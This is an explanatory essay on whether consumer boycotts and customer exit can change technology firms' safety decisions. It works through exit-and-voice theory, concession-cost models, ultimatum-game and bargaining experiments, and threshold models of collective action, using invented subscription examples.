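# How consumer boycotts and customer exit influence technology firms' safety decisions

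## How could losing customers change a company's safety decision?

A consumer boycott is an organised refusal to buy or use a company's products because of a grievance or in support of a demand. With technology firms, the grievance is sometimes about safety. Customers may think that a company released a product before testing it properly, loosened the restrictions on it or kept it available after it had hurt people. A safety decision is a company's choice about releasing, restricting, testing, monitoring or withdrawing a product in view of the harm it may do. Whether customers can change such a decision by leaving depends on what the company loses when they go, how long they stay away and what the company would lose by giving in.

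### Exit and voice

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how customers and members correct an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means ceasing to use or buy a company's product, alone or with others, for any reason. Voice means complaining to the company or publicly demanding change, with or without leaving. A boycott combines the two, since boycotters leave and announce why. A buycott means buying from a company to reward its conduct. A company learns very little from exit without voice, because a subscriber who cancels over a safety policy looks the same in its accounts as one who cancels to save money.

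Hirschman's best-known argument is that exit can weaken voice. He had seen the Nigerian railways continue to serve shippers badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained most had they stayed, switched to lorries. Losing their freight had little effect on the railway because it could draw on public money. Similarly, if a technology firm's most safety-minded users leave early, its managers could be left hearing mainly from users who are content or want fewer restrictions. If the firm runs on investors' money, losing those users' fees might also have little effect.

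Complaints get much of their force from the possibility that the complainer will leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* turns Hirschman's argument into a game in which leaving is costly and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is also costly, but it earns members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. That surplus would not exist if nobody would ever leave.

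*Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) reaches a related conclusion about markets with few sellers. It models voice as a standing understanding between a firm and its customers, and predicts more of it in these markets. The paper tested this with tweets to major US airlines and found that passengers tweeted more when service got worse. This is decent evidence that customers speak up about faults they can see, but a skipped safety test is much harder for them to see than a late flight.

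### What each kind of customer can withhold

A technology firm's customers include people and organisations, and some pay nothing. They also differ in their switching costs, which are the time, money, data or contacts they lose by changing provider.

| Customer | What leaving withholds | What makes leaving costly |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Attention, data, and the user numbers that impress investors | Saved history, friends on the service |
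| Subscribers | Monthly fees, and often data as well | Saved history, habits, prepaid terms |
| Business buyers | Large contracts, and a respected name on the client list | Contract terms, staff training |
| Developers who build on the product | Usage fees, and the applications that bring in other users | Rewriting and retesting software |
| Advertisers | Money, while the audience stays | No equally large audience elsewhere |
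| Governments | Contracts, and the standing of an official supplier | Procurement rules, security approvals |

The number of customers who leave is a poor measure of the pressure on a company. A single business contract worth $24 million a year brings in as much as 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month. A free user who leaves takes away no fees and may save the company the cost of serving them, though a large fall in free users could still worry advertisers and investors. When the customer is a government, the official who can cancel a contract may belong to the same administration that writes the rules, so it can be hard to tell whether a company that gives way feared losing the contract or being regulated.

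### When a company gives way

A company makes a concession when it changes its conduct in a way that gives boycotters some or all of what they asked for. It has a financial reason to concede when it expects to lose more by holding out than conceding would cost. The expected loss should include only what a concession would prevent, so customers who will never return don't count. The costs of conceding include delayed sales, extra testing, the loss of customers who liked the product as it was, and the risk of encouraging other groups to make demands.

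In *The Calculus of Compromise*, the political scientist Joseph Luders (2012) explains how the American civil rights movement won concessions from hostile local authorities and businesses. He compares the disruption costs a movement imposes on its target with the concession costs the target would bear by giving in. He also applies this comparison to third parties.

Some invented round numbers show how it works for a subscription business. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and 500,000 of them leave over the planned release of a new feature. They want the company to delay it for outside testing. The company loses $10 million a month in fees but saves $4 million a month that it would have spent on serving these people, so it is $6 million a month worse off. Delay and testing would cost it $30 million in total. Assume for the moment that everyone returns as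 soon as it agrees. Writing *m* for the monthly loss, *T* for the number of months the boycott would otherwise continue and *C* for the cost of conceding, the company should concede if

*m* × *T* > *C*.

If the managers expect the boycott to fade after three months, holding out costs $18 million and they should hold out. If they expect it to last a year, holding out costs $72 million and they should concede. The break-even point is five months. The feature, the danger and the number of boycotters are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how long the managers expect the boycott to last.

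The managers have to guess *T* in advance. Suppose they expect the boycott either to collapse after two months or to last twelve. If they put the chance of twelve months at 20%, the expected length is four months and the expected loss is $24 million, too little to make them concede. At 40%, the expected length is six months, the expected loss is $36 million, and conceding becomes cheaper. Boycotters can therefore gain a lot by convincing managers that they will hold out. For this reason, the subject is related to the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes a split of money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Money already lost does not affect the decision. A company that has held out for four months and expects three more faces the same choice as one that expects three months at the start.

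The assumption that every customer would return is optimistic. If only half would, a concession would avert $3 million in losses a month, and the boycott would have to last more than ten months for the concession to save the company money. Customers who have moved their work to a rival and found it just as good won't come back if the company concedes, so their departure gives it no reason to do so.

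Companies can also grant part of what boycotters want. In the twelve-month case, suppose that publishing a summary of its own tests would cost the company $5 million and bring back four in five of the customers who left. The remaining boycott would cost $14.4 million, for a total of $19.4 million, which is less than the $30 million for the full concession or the $72 million for holding out. A company that reasons this way will look for the least expensive concession that divides its critics.

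Governments have done the same. Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* applies Luders's scheme to the Northern Ireland government's handling of the civil rights movement in 1968. That November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, offered a reform package that promised fairer allocation of public housing but left out universal suffrage in local elections, one of the movement's main demands. The moderate groups called a truce, but the student radicals planned another march.

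Luders would expect such half-measures when disruption costs and concession costs are both high. In Turner and De Fazio's account of the scheme, a target gives in when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. When both are high, it wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression; when both are low, it follows local custom. A large technology firm facing a serious boycott of its main product would probably have high costs of both kinds, so announcements of a review or a new advisory board would be unsurprising.

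The scheme failed for one of the people Turner and De Fazio studied. William Craig, the minister of home affairs, faced high costs whether he gave in or resisted, so the scheme predicted that he would waver. Instead, he resisted throughout, lost his cabinet post and went on opposing the movement for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the explanation should include ideology and emotion as well as rational costs. This is only one case, and a politician with loyalist voters behind him is in a different position from a chief executive. Still, some technology companies have founders with firm convictions and enough votes to overrule everyone else. At those companies, *m* × *T* > *C* may describe what a more dispassionate manager would do rather than what the founder will do.

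### Showing that customers made the difference

Anyone who claims that a boycott changed a safety decision has to establish four links:

1. Customers left, in numbers beyond the usual turnover.
2. The company noticed, and connected the departures with its safety decision.
3. It changed the decision because of them.
4. The change lasted and reduced harm.

Campaigns often fail at the start, because announcing a boycott is much easier than keeping one up. Egorov (2018), an economist at Northwestern University, notes that people declare boycotts of airlines on Twitter after stories such as the dragging of a passenger from a flight, but these boycotts rarely get going. Counts of posts, petition signatures and pledges are evidence of what customers say (voice). Evidence that customers have left (exit) would be cancellations, falling use or lost contracts, preferably compared with the company's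 normal figures and with its competitors.

A company may not notice that customers are leaving. Hirschman pointed out that competing firms may exchange their unhappy customers. If two companies each lose 100,000 people to the other, neither sees its total fall, so neither has much reason to ask what went wrong. A fast-growing company may also miss the departures, because new customers more than replace those who leave. Exit is more effective when combined with voice, because a stated reason lets managers tell a safety protest from ordinary turnover.

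Causation is the hardest part to show, because whatever provokes a boycott tends to provoke other groups at the same time. Employees may threaten to resign, and investors may worry about the share price. Courts can award damages or forbid a practice, regulators can open an investigation, and the press can embarrass the company in front of all of them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build or use AI systems. It sorts the challengers into affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional collectives, and regulators, with no separate category for customers, although some affected individuals were surely customers. According to the paper, employee protests halted Google's work on Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. If customers had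 been boycotting Google's search engine in the same weeks, the boycott's organisers could easily have claimed credit for that decision.

A boycott's effect is also hard to identify because a company may change its practices to avoid regulation. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a group of activists and, in one version, a public regulator. Without the regulator, activists may keep up a costly boycott to make the firm more likely to regulate itself. With the regulator, the firm regulates itself to forestall public rules, and the activists start and continue boycotts to make such rules more likely. An outside observer would see a boycott followed by a voluntary change in both versions, although the firm is responding to the boycott itself in the first and trying to head off a law in the second. Customers may have mattered in both, but a campaign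 that worked by raising the threat of a law may achieve little where no such threat exists.

Internal documents are the best way to separate these causes. Turner and De Fazio read cabinet papers and letters to see what ministers were weighing at the time, and revised their view of who was to blame for a ban on marches in Derry. A letter from the police showed that they had not advised the ban, which came largely from Craig. For companies, the nearest equivalents are emails released in lawsuits, board minutes and the accounts of former staff. Without these, researchers can still check whether the change came soon after customers left, whether the lost revenue was close to the cost of the concession, and whether rivals facing the same scandal without a boycott made the same change. Even if there were other causes, losing customers influenced the decision if the company would have decided differently,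 or later, had they stayed.

A company can also reverse a change once attention moves elsewhere. Pi and colleagues found that success in the 43 disputes was often partial, reversible or limited in scope, and they advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection cannot show how often challenges succeed in general, but it does give reason to check a concession again after a year. Even a lasting policy change may not reduce harm, since a company can add a warning that nobody reads or withdraw a feature that users then find elsewhere.

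### Why safety is harder to influence than price or quality

Customers often can't tell how safe a product is, even after using it for years, though they can see its price and usually judge its quality after some use. Suppose a product causes serious harm once in every million uses. Someone who uses it 1,000 times a year has about a 99.9% chance of seeing no harm that year. If the company cuts its testing and the product becomes ten times as dangerous, the chance is still about 99%. Almost nobody would notice the change from their own experience, so customers have to rely on outside testers, journalists, leaks or the company's own publications. As a result, many safety boycotts begin only after someone has been harmed.

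Better information would solve only part of the problem, because much of the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a pensioner defrauded with the help of a language model. Economists call this a negative externality and count it as a market failure. For example, a service might be worth $5 a month more to each user than the next-best alternative, but cause $8 a month in expected harm per user, $1 of it to the user and $7 to strangers. A fully informed user who considers only their own interests gains $4 a month by staying, even though this leaves users and strangers together $3 worse off. The strangers have no subscription to cancel, so users would have to leave out of conscience, each giving up $4 a month.

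Regulation is the usual remedy for this sort of market failure. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, describes companies deploying increasingly powerful AI products with little regulatory oversight, and states outside the European Union hesitating to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. Where regulators hold back, conscientious customers are one of the few remaining sources of pressure, but they are a weak substitute for a rule that binds every seller.

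Customers can also push a company towards less safety. Users notice restrictions, identity checks and delays every day, but they don't see the harm these measures prevent, which would often have fallen on other people. If the 500,000 subscribers in the example had left because the product refused too many of their requests, losing the same $6 million a month would have given the company a reason to loosen its safeguards.

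## What do bargaining theory and experiments say about refusing a bad offer?

The boycotters in the previous section's example could win a delay only if managers expected them to stay away for more than five months. Staying away also hurts the customers, who give up a product they would otherwise buy. Managers therefore have to judge whether people will accept that loss to punish a company. Economists have studied this kind of refusal since the late 1970s, mostly with the ultimatum game.

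### The ultimatum game

One player, the proposer, makes one offer to divide a sum such as $10. The other player, the responder, can only accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. A responder offered $1 is choosing between $1 and nothing, so she takes the dollar. She would take a cent for the same reason. The proposer can predict this, so he offers the smallest amount he can and keeps nearly everything.

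The responder would do much better if she could bind herself to reject any offer below $5. If the proposer knew she was bound, even a selfish proposer would offer $5. Neither could then gain by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that the same reasoning can support any division of the money. Game theorists usually rule out divisions that depend on such a threat because the threat isn't credible. Once the responder is offered $1, rejecting it would cost her a dollar. Boycotters have the same problem, since they often have to give up the product after the company has made its decision.

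Real players depart from the selfish prediction. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, in which proposers demanded about 65% of the money on average and the most common offer was an equal split. Responders rejected some offers that would have earned them money. Thousands of experiments later, Güth and Kocher put the average offer at 40–50% of the total. Responders almost always accept offers of that size, but they accept fewer as offers get smaller, and acceptance approaches zero below 20%. Given these rejections, a proposer makes the most money by offering about 40% or an equal split. A responder loses money by rejecting an offer, but responders as a group earn far more than they would if they all accepted every offer.

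Proposers might share money out of generosity rather than fear of rejection. The dictator game helps separate these motives because the other player can't refuse. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) note in *The nature of human altruism* that people give away much less in this game than in the ultimatum game. They also report that responders in many cultures reject low offers, even when the stakes are high. For their review, they had ten proposers play ten rounds, with a different responder each time. Proposers who had just been rejected raised their next offer by 7% of the total, or 70 cents out of $10. The increase went to the next responder, not to the one who gave up money by rejecting the earlier offer. A boycott of one product might similarly benefit buyers of the company's next product, including those who never joined the boycott.

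In the ultimatum game, the responder punishes unfair treatment of herself, whereas many safety boycotts concern harm to strangers. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment that is closer to these boycotts. An allocator had 100 units of money and could give any amount to a recipient who had none. A third person with 50 units and no stake in the split could then pay to punish the allocator, who lost three units for each one spent. Fifty-five percent of the third parties punished allocators who gave less than half, and they punished more as the gift got smaller.

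The three-to-one ratio is plausible for a subscription. Each boycotter in the earlier example cost the company $12 a month after savings, so a user who lost $4 a month in convenience by leaving would face the same ratio. But Fehr and Fischbacher found, in experiments on giving and on contributing to a common fund, that people do less for others when it costs them more. So a user with years of saved work on a service may care as much as the bystanders did and still stay. The bystanders also knew exactly what the allocator had kept, whereas customers seldom know how much a company saved by cutting a test.

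### When others can see the record

A responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest offer she will take. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people raise this threshold when others are watching. Participants played ten ultimatum games in a row, each with a new partner and 10 units to divide. The proposer could see which offers the responder had rejected before in one condition, and knew nothing about her in the other. Responders stated their threshold in every round.

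When nobody could see their record, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged about 3 units. When their records became visible, this threshold immediately rose to more than 4, and proposers had to offer more. Responders who played in the opposite order lowered their thresholds as soon as their records disappeared. Of the 94 responders, 82% asked for more when proposers could see their history, and the rest hardly changed. Responders therefore understood when being tough would benefit them, so confusion doesn't explain why they still refused to go much below 3 when it wouldn't. Something like principle accounts for most of the average threshold, and reputation adds another unit or so.

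Reputation might be enough to make refusing a bad offer profitable, even for responders with no sense of injustice. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) presents an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Each strategy consists of an amount to offer and a minimum to accept. If proposers know nothing about responders, the population evolves towards tiny offers and responders who accept them, because anyone who refuses money earns less than someone who takes it. If proposers can sometimes learn what a responder accepted in the past, accepting a small offer invites more small offers. Refusal can then be profitable, and fair offers and high minimums can take over. The model doesn't show that human fairness began this way.

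A software company rarely checks whether a particular subscriber followed through on her last threat to leave, but it can see how long the last boycott lasted and how many customers returned without winning a concession. Customers who quit publicly and return within three weeks therefore make the next threat less believable, including other people's. Large business buyers are more like the responders in the experiment. A bank that renegotiates its software contract every year deals with few suppliers, and their salespeople will remember whether it walked away last time.

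### Imitating someone who never gives in

In reputational bargaining, a party gains when others believe it won't give way. The idea owes much to Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). They consider an established firm that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a competitor with low prices costs the firm more than sharing the market, so a competitor who was sure that the firm cared only about profit would expect it to share. But if competitors think there is a small chance that the firm always fights, even a firm that cares only about profit will fight the early ones so that later ones still think it might always fight.

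The same thing can happen in an ultimatum game with two rounds. Suppose a responder meets two proposers in turn, and the second sees what happened with the first. Each proposer has $10 and can offer $5 or $2. One responder in five is stubborn and never accepts $2, while the others are flexible and care only about money. Proposers can't tell which type they face.

If there were only one round, a flexible responder would take $2. A proposer who offered $2 would have an 80% chance of keeping $8, for an average of $6.40. That is more than the $5 he would get from an equal split, so he would make the low offer.

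With two rounds, a flexible responder who takes $2 from the first proposer gives herself away. The second proposer also offers her $2, and she ends up with $4. If she refuses the first $2, the second proposer may think she is stubborn and offer $5. This can't work if every flexible responder refuses, because a refusal would then reveal nothing. In equilibrium, they refuse with probability 5/12. A proposer who sees a refusal then puts the chance of stubbornness at

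0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 5/12) = 37.5%.

At that level, he earns $5 on average from either offer (62.5% of $8 is $5). He offers $5 two-thirds of the time, so a flexible responder who refused at the start gets $4 on average, the same as if she had accepted.

If the first proposer offers $2, the responder refuses 53% of the time, so he makes only $3.73 on average. He therefore offers $5, even though he thinks there is an 80% chance that she would accept a low offer in a one-round game. A flexible responder accepts the $5 and then $2 from the second proposer, so she earns $7 instead of $4 without having to refuse anything.

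A minority of customers who would leave for good can therefore protect a larger number who wouldn't, as long as the company can't tell the two groups apart and expects to deal with them again. The protection disappears in the final round of bargaining. It would also be weak if the company had good data on who was likely to return, or if it cared only about this quarter's sales.

Companies can pretend to be stubborn too. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses bargaining in which either side may be inflexible and a flexible party can pretend to be. When both sides pretend, they take longer to agree, and the delay wastes some of what they are bargaining over. Suppose two parties are dividing $10, each insists on $6, and a deal loses 1% of its value for every week of waiting. A party that gives in now gets $4. Waiting another week costs it about 4 cents, but it gains $2 if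 the other side gives in during that week, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 2%. In equilibrium, each side has about a 2% chance of giving in each week, so the standoff can easily last for months even if both would have preferred to settle on the first day.

In Abreu and Gul's model, the delay before agreement vanishes as inflexible parties become very rare. If there are also enough different kinds of them, each side's share of the gains is inversely proportional to the rate at which it discounts the future, so the more patient side gets more. If customers discount at 3% a month and the company at 1%, the customers get a quarter of the gains and the company three-quarters. This puts people who use a product every day and miss it immediately at a disadvantage. A company with plenty of cash can wait, though one that is about to sell shares might not be able to.

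Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested this model in the laboratory in *Bargaining and Reputation*. They included some obstinate players, whose demands the experimenters had fixed, so that ordinary participants had somebody to imitate. Some participants did imitate them, as the theory predicted, while others made modest demands that were compatible with what the obstinate players wanted. But people made aggressive demands more often than the model predicted, and their conflicts lasted longer. The results are good evidence that people understand the value of looking stubborn, but they also suggest that people can overdo it. The same could happen in a boycott if organisers and managers each believe that the other side is about to give in.

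### Many buyers facing one seller

The responder in an ordinary ultimatum game has a lot of power, because the proposer can't make a deal without her. If there are several responders and the proposer needs only one of them, he may lose nothing if one refuses.

Suppose that each responder would reject an offer of $1 out of $10 with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. A proposer facing one responder would get nothing 80% of the time. With four responders, the proposer gets nothing only if all of them refuse, which happens about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The proposer keeps $9 the other 59% of the time and makes about $5.31 on average, more than the $5 from an equal split. With ten responders, all of them refuse only 11% of the time.

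This calculation probably understates the problem, because competition also gives responders less reason to refuse. In the two-player game, a responder who rejects an unfair split prevents the proposer from profiting. With competitors, she may give up her own share only for another responder to accept the offer. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009), in *Fairness, errors and the power of competition*, found that adding one competing responder greatly changed how both sides behaved and what offers responders accepted. They argue that selfishness and perfect rationality can't explain the size of the change, and that an adequate model needs both fairness concerns and mistakes. In a much smaller and less formal exercise, Hauert's *Ultimatum game with responder competition*, the proposer faced four responders and offered 9.5 points out of 100 on average. This is consistent with competition weakening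 refusal, but an average from only six games is weak evidence on its own.

A subscription business falls somewhere between the game with a lone responder and the game with competing responders. No single customer can block the whole deal, as a lone responder can. But the company can usually serve everyone who wants to subscribe, so one customer's acceptance doesn't replace another's, and the company loses the margin on anyone who leaves. The analogy with competing responders is closest when demand exceeds what the company can supply, because someone on the waiting list takes the empty place and the company loses almost nothing.

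In *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, Tyran and Engelmann (2005) tested consumer boycotts in a laboratory experiment. Participants acted as firms and consumers in a competitive retail market, under two conditions that differed only in how hard it was for consumers to organise and enforce a boycott. When the experimenters suddenly raised the firms' costs, firms raised prices suddenly, and consumers frequently responded by boycotting.

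The boycotts in Tyran and Engelmann's experiment didn't hold prices down, even when the experimenters eliminated the difficulty of acting together, so free riding by consumers can't explain the failure. Consumers gained nothing on balance, and the market became less efficient because people missed purchases that would have benefited both buyer and seller. Tyran and Engelmann conclude that consumers apparently boycotted to punish firms for price rises that seemed unfair.

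These results count against the idea that boycotts would work if customers were better organised. But the firms in this market had a good reason not to give way. Their costs had risen, and competition tends to leave sellers with thin margins, so returning to the old price could have meant selling at a loss. A company with comfortable enough margins to pay for a month of outside testing might respond differently. Buyers in the experiment could also see prices immediately, whereas customers can't immediately see how safe a product is. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people boycott than about how likely they are to win a concession from a rich company.

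### What a boycott reveals to the company

Boycotts would be hard to explain if managers knew exactly how many customers would leave and for how long. A company that was going to give in could do so beforehand and avoid the losses. If it wasn't, customers who wanted only to change its conduct would have no reason to start a boycott.

Innes's *A Theory of Consumer Boycotts under Symmetric Information and Imperfect Competition* (2006) shows how boycotts can occur without any such uncertainty. It models two competing firms and an environmental organisation that invests in preparing a boycott. A large investment produces a short boycott, because the target soon complies. With a smaller investment, the boycott can persist without the target ever complying, while some of its customers move to a cleaner competitor. A long boycott is therefore not necessarily a strong one, since it might last because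 the target can bear it. Any benefit would then come from helping the competitor.

*A signaling theory of consumer boycotts* (Heijnen and van der Made, 2012) instead models a firm that doesn't know how much its customers care. Changing its conduct is profitable only if they care a great deal, so even mildly concerned customers have a reason to boycott, to look more concerned than they are. Every equilibrium of the model includes some chance of a boycott, even though people are tempted to leave the effort to others. If a boycott occurs, the firm always gives in.

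The earlier subscription example can show why a firm would give in to customers who might be bluffing. Holding out cost that company $18 million in a three-month boycott and $72 million in a year-long one, while conceding cost $30 million. Suppose very concerned customers would stay away for a year and mildly concerned ones for three months. Conceding then has the lower expected cost if the company believes there is more than about a 22% chance that its customers are very concerned. Initially, it puts the chance at only 10%, so it does nothing.

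Very concerned customers always start a boycott, and mildly concerned ones do so with probability *b*. When a boycott begins, the company revises its estimate from 10% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *b*).

This stays above 22% as long as *b* is below about 39%, so mildly concerned customers can bluff more than a third of the time and still get what they want. If they bluffed much more often, managers would learn to ignore boycotts, and very concerned customers would have to stay away for longer to prove their concern. This problem is especially likely with posts that announce a departure, because they take almost no effort.

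Heijnen and van der Made's model assumes that conceding is worthwhile for a firm if its customers care enough, and the firm in the model always gives in. That assumption may not have held in Tyran and Engelmann's experimental market, where firms did not lower their prices, so the two findings are compatible. Before predicting how a boycott will end, it helps to ask whether any believable level of customer anger would make the concession worthwhile. If not, the firm may change nothing even when the boycott reveals a great deal of anger.

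When two firms compete, the threat of boycotts can raise both firms' expected profits. Haan (2023), in *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts*, shows this by adding boycotts to a standard model in which the firms compete for customers whose tastes lie along a line between them. A firm that complies more with consumers' wishes has higher costs but is less likely to be boycotted, and firms comply more when a boycott would be stronger. Expected profits can still rise because each firm gains more when its competitor is boycotted than it loses when it is boycotted itself. Boycotts might therefore hurt an industry less than the boycotted company's losses suggest.

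Haan finds that more competition has an ambiguous effect on compliance. Egorov and Harstad are more definite in an LSE article titled *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*. They might be right, since customers with a good alternative can more easily leave and stay away. But competition also leaves a company less money to spend on safety, just as it left the firms in the laboratory market little room to hold prices down. Competition probably helps customers most when they can easily switch and the company still makes enough profit to pay for what they want.

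### Refusing in proportion

A responder who rejects everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who believes $4 is fair. But if she always accepts $4, proposers learn to offer $4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a compromise in which the responder sometimes accepts unfair offers, but just rarely enough that the proposer can't profit from making them. People have since discussed this on the web forum LessWrong as a way of dealing with threats.

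With $10 to split and $5 as the fair share, suppose that the proposer offers $3. He would keep $7. If the responder accepts with a probability of exactly 5/7, he makes 5/7 × $7 = $5 on average, the same as he would from a fair offer. She therefore accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7, which brings his average to slightly less than $5. More generally, if the total is *P*, the proposer's fair share is *F* and the offer is *y*, she accepts an unfair offer with a probability just under

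*F* / (*P* − *y*).

| Offer | Proposer keeps if she accepts | She accepts with a probability just under | Her average take is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A selfish proposer who knows the rule offers $5, and she accepts. Someone who sincerely thinks $4 is fair still gets a deal about five times in six, so an honest disagreement wastes much less than it would if she refused every offer below $5. The waste grows as the offer gets worse. When the offer is $3, the players lose the whole $10 slightly more than two times in seven, an average loss of about $2.86.

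Responders in experiments don't follow this rule. They almost always accept offers of 40%, which lets a proposer keep nearly $6 on average. They almost always reject offers well below 20%, which is harsher than the rule requires. If customers behave similarly, a company can profit from small reductions in safety even though a large one would cause an uproar. It could also make a large reduction in several small steps.

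For a crowd of customers, the rule applies to the share who leave. The company with 10 million subscribers loses $12 a month for each one who leaves. If it saves $3 million a month by skipping outside tests, that decision becomes unprofitable once more than 250,000 people, or 2.5% of its subscribers, leave. If a worse decision saves it $12 million a month, more than a million have to leave. To deter a decision, enough people have to leave to wipe out the gain from it, and managers have to expect this before they decide. This doesn't require every customer to quit or the company to be in danger of bankruptcy.

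Customers wouldn't have to decide at random, either. People have different acceptance thresholds, so a slightly bad decision would drive away a few of them and a terrible one would drive away many more. But there is no guarantee that the right number would leave. Customers would have to know roughly how much the company was saving, and those who left would make the sacrifice for everyone who stayed. Each customer would therefore have a reason to free ride, staying in the hope that others will leave.

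One participant in the forum discussions doubted that the rule would help someone facing a much stronger opponent. A citizen who refused with some probability to pay taxes wouldn't discourage the government from collecting them, because the government could easily crush one person. One subscriber among 10 million is similarly powerless alone, although the company would ignore her rather than crush her. Another participant asked whether people should revise their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers. If they do, a stubborn opponent can push them into accepting less and less, but if they don't, a complicated negotiation could waste nearly as much as if they never gave in.

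The rule also depends on knowing what is fair, and people disagree about this even in the laboratory. An equal split looks obvious when an experimenter hands two strangers some money, but less so when they have paid for or earned their roles. Güth and Kocher describe experiments by Güth and Tietz in which participants bid for the two roles and paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Equal splits almost disappeared, and proposers offered around a third. Equal sharing also weakened in other experiments, where the people who did better in a quiz became proposers. The founders of a technology company might similarly feel that they earned their position, and could sincerely believe a policy is generous when their customers find it insulting.

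An equal split is hard to define for safety because the company and its customers are dividing more than money, and much of the risk may fall on people who take no part in the bargain. Customers also disagree about safeguards. If 250,000 subscribers would leave when the company removed a safeguard and another 250,000 would leave when it kept it, the company would lose $3 million a month either way, so the threats would give it no reason to favor either choice.

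## When can many separate customers act together?

In the invented example, more than 250,000 of the company's 10 million subscribers had to be willing to leave to stop it from skipping outside tests. Each had a strong reason to free ride by letting others leave instead, because a subscriber who leaves bears the whole burden of doing so herself, while her departure alone is very unlikely to change the company's decision.

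### Why anyone joins

Suppose a subscriber values the inconvenience of leaving at $4 a month, the boycott lasts six months, and the safety improvement it might win is worth $50 to her. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her departure changes the company's decision, she accepts $24 worth of inconvenience for an expected gain of half a cent.

In *The Boycott Puzzle*, John and Klein (2003) discuss free riding and the small-agent problem, their term for how little influence each person has. Together, the two problems seem to leave an individual with little or no reason to take part, yet boycotts happen. To explain why, John and Klein classify people's motives and build them into an economic model.

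Concern for other people can change the calculation a lot. If the subscriber values a benefit to each of the other subscribers at 1% of the same benefit to herself, the improvement is worth about $5 million to her, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it is worth $500, far more than the $24 it would cost her to leave. But if the company is almost certain to hold out, or to give in, whatever she does, her chance of changing the decision could be so small that leaving wouldn't be worth $24 even to a generous person.

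Some people boycott for reasons that don't depend on whether their participation changes the outcome. *Why we Boycott* reports a study of consumers during a real boycott of a multinational that had closed factories. People who found the closures egregious were more likely to join, though only a minority did. The wish to make a difference and the chance to feel better about oneself also helped predict who joined. Faunalytics' *What Motivates Consumers To Participate In Boycotts* summarises a study of comments from people who signed boycott petitions, who gave similar reasons. They wanted the company to stop, but they also expressed anger, a desire to punish it and a sense of moral duty. Some of them may have kept buying, however.

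For many customers to act together, they need to think the boycott will work. In *Withholding Consumption*, Sen, Gurhan-Canli and Morwitz (2001) found that people's decisions about joining a boycott depended on how likely they thought it was to succeed, on social pressure and on what they would have to give up. The first two depend on what other customers do, so many people may be waiting for others to join.

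### How one cautious customer can stop a boycott

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of waiting in 1978. He gave each person a threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before she does. (This is different from the acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game.)

Suppose ten customers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where a threshold is the number of others who must leave before that customer will. The customer with a threshold of 0 leaves first. That departure is enough for the second customer to leave, two departures are enough for the third, and so on until all ten have left.

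If the customer with a threshold of 1 instead needs to see two departures, the first customer still leaves but nobody follows, so the boycott ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and a survey of how angry the customers were would show little difference between the two groups. A gap later in the sequence stops fewer people from leaving. If the customer with a threshold of 5 had been the one to need an extra departure, five people would have left before the boycott stalled.

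A completed boycott can also collapse. If the first customer gets tired and returns for good, the other nine each see only eight others still boycotting. The customer who needed nine others to take part goes back, then the one who needed eight, until everyone is a customer again. Managers who know this may wait for the first returns before they consider conceding.

This model takes thresholds as given, whereas *Voting with your Pocketbook* (Diermeier and Van Mieghem, 2008) starts from costs and benefits. In its first game, a firm gives in if enough of its concerned customers leave. Suppose there are ten such customers, six must leave, leaving costs each $24, and winning is worth $50 to each. A customer who expects fewer than five others to leave would lose $24 by joining. If she expects six or more others to leave, she gets the $50 anyway. Joining benefits her only if exactly five others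 leave.

If every customer makes a definite choice, the game's outcome is stable only if nobody leaves or exactly six customers do. There are 210 possible groups of six, and the customers have no obvious way to settle on one.

Diermeier and Van Mieghem therefore let customers reconsider one at a time, in random order, after seeing how many have left. Each usually, but not always, chooses what benefits her more at that moment, and nobody plans ahead. Starting from zero, the first five people have to leave against their own interest, and the sixth is the first to benefit from leaving. Whether boycotts occur in the long run depends on how much consumers lose and gain from them. This fits the observation, which the simpler game can't explain, that calls for a boycott are more likely to succeed when there is a cheap substitute or people care a lot about the issue.

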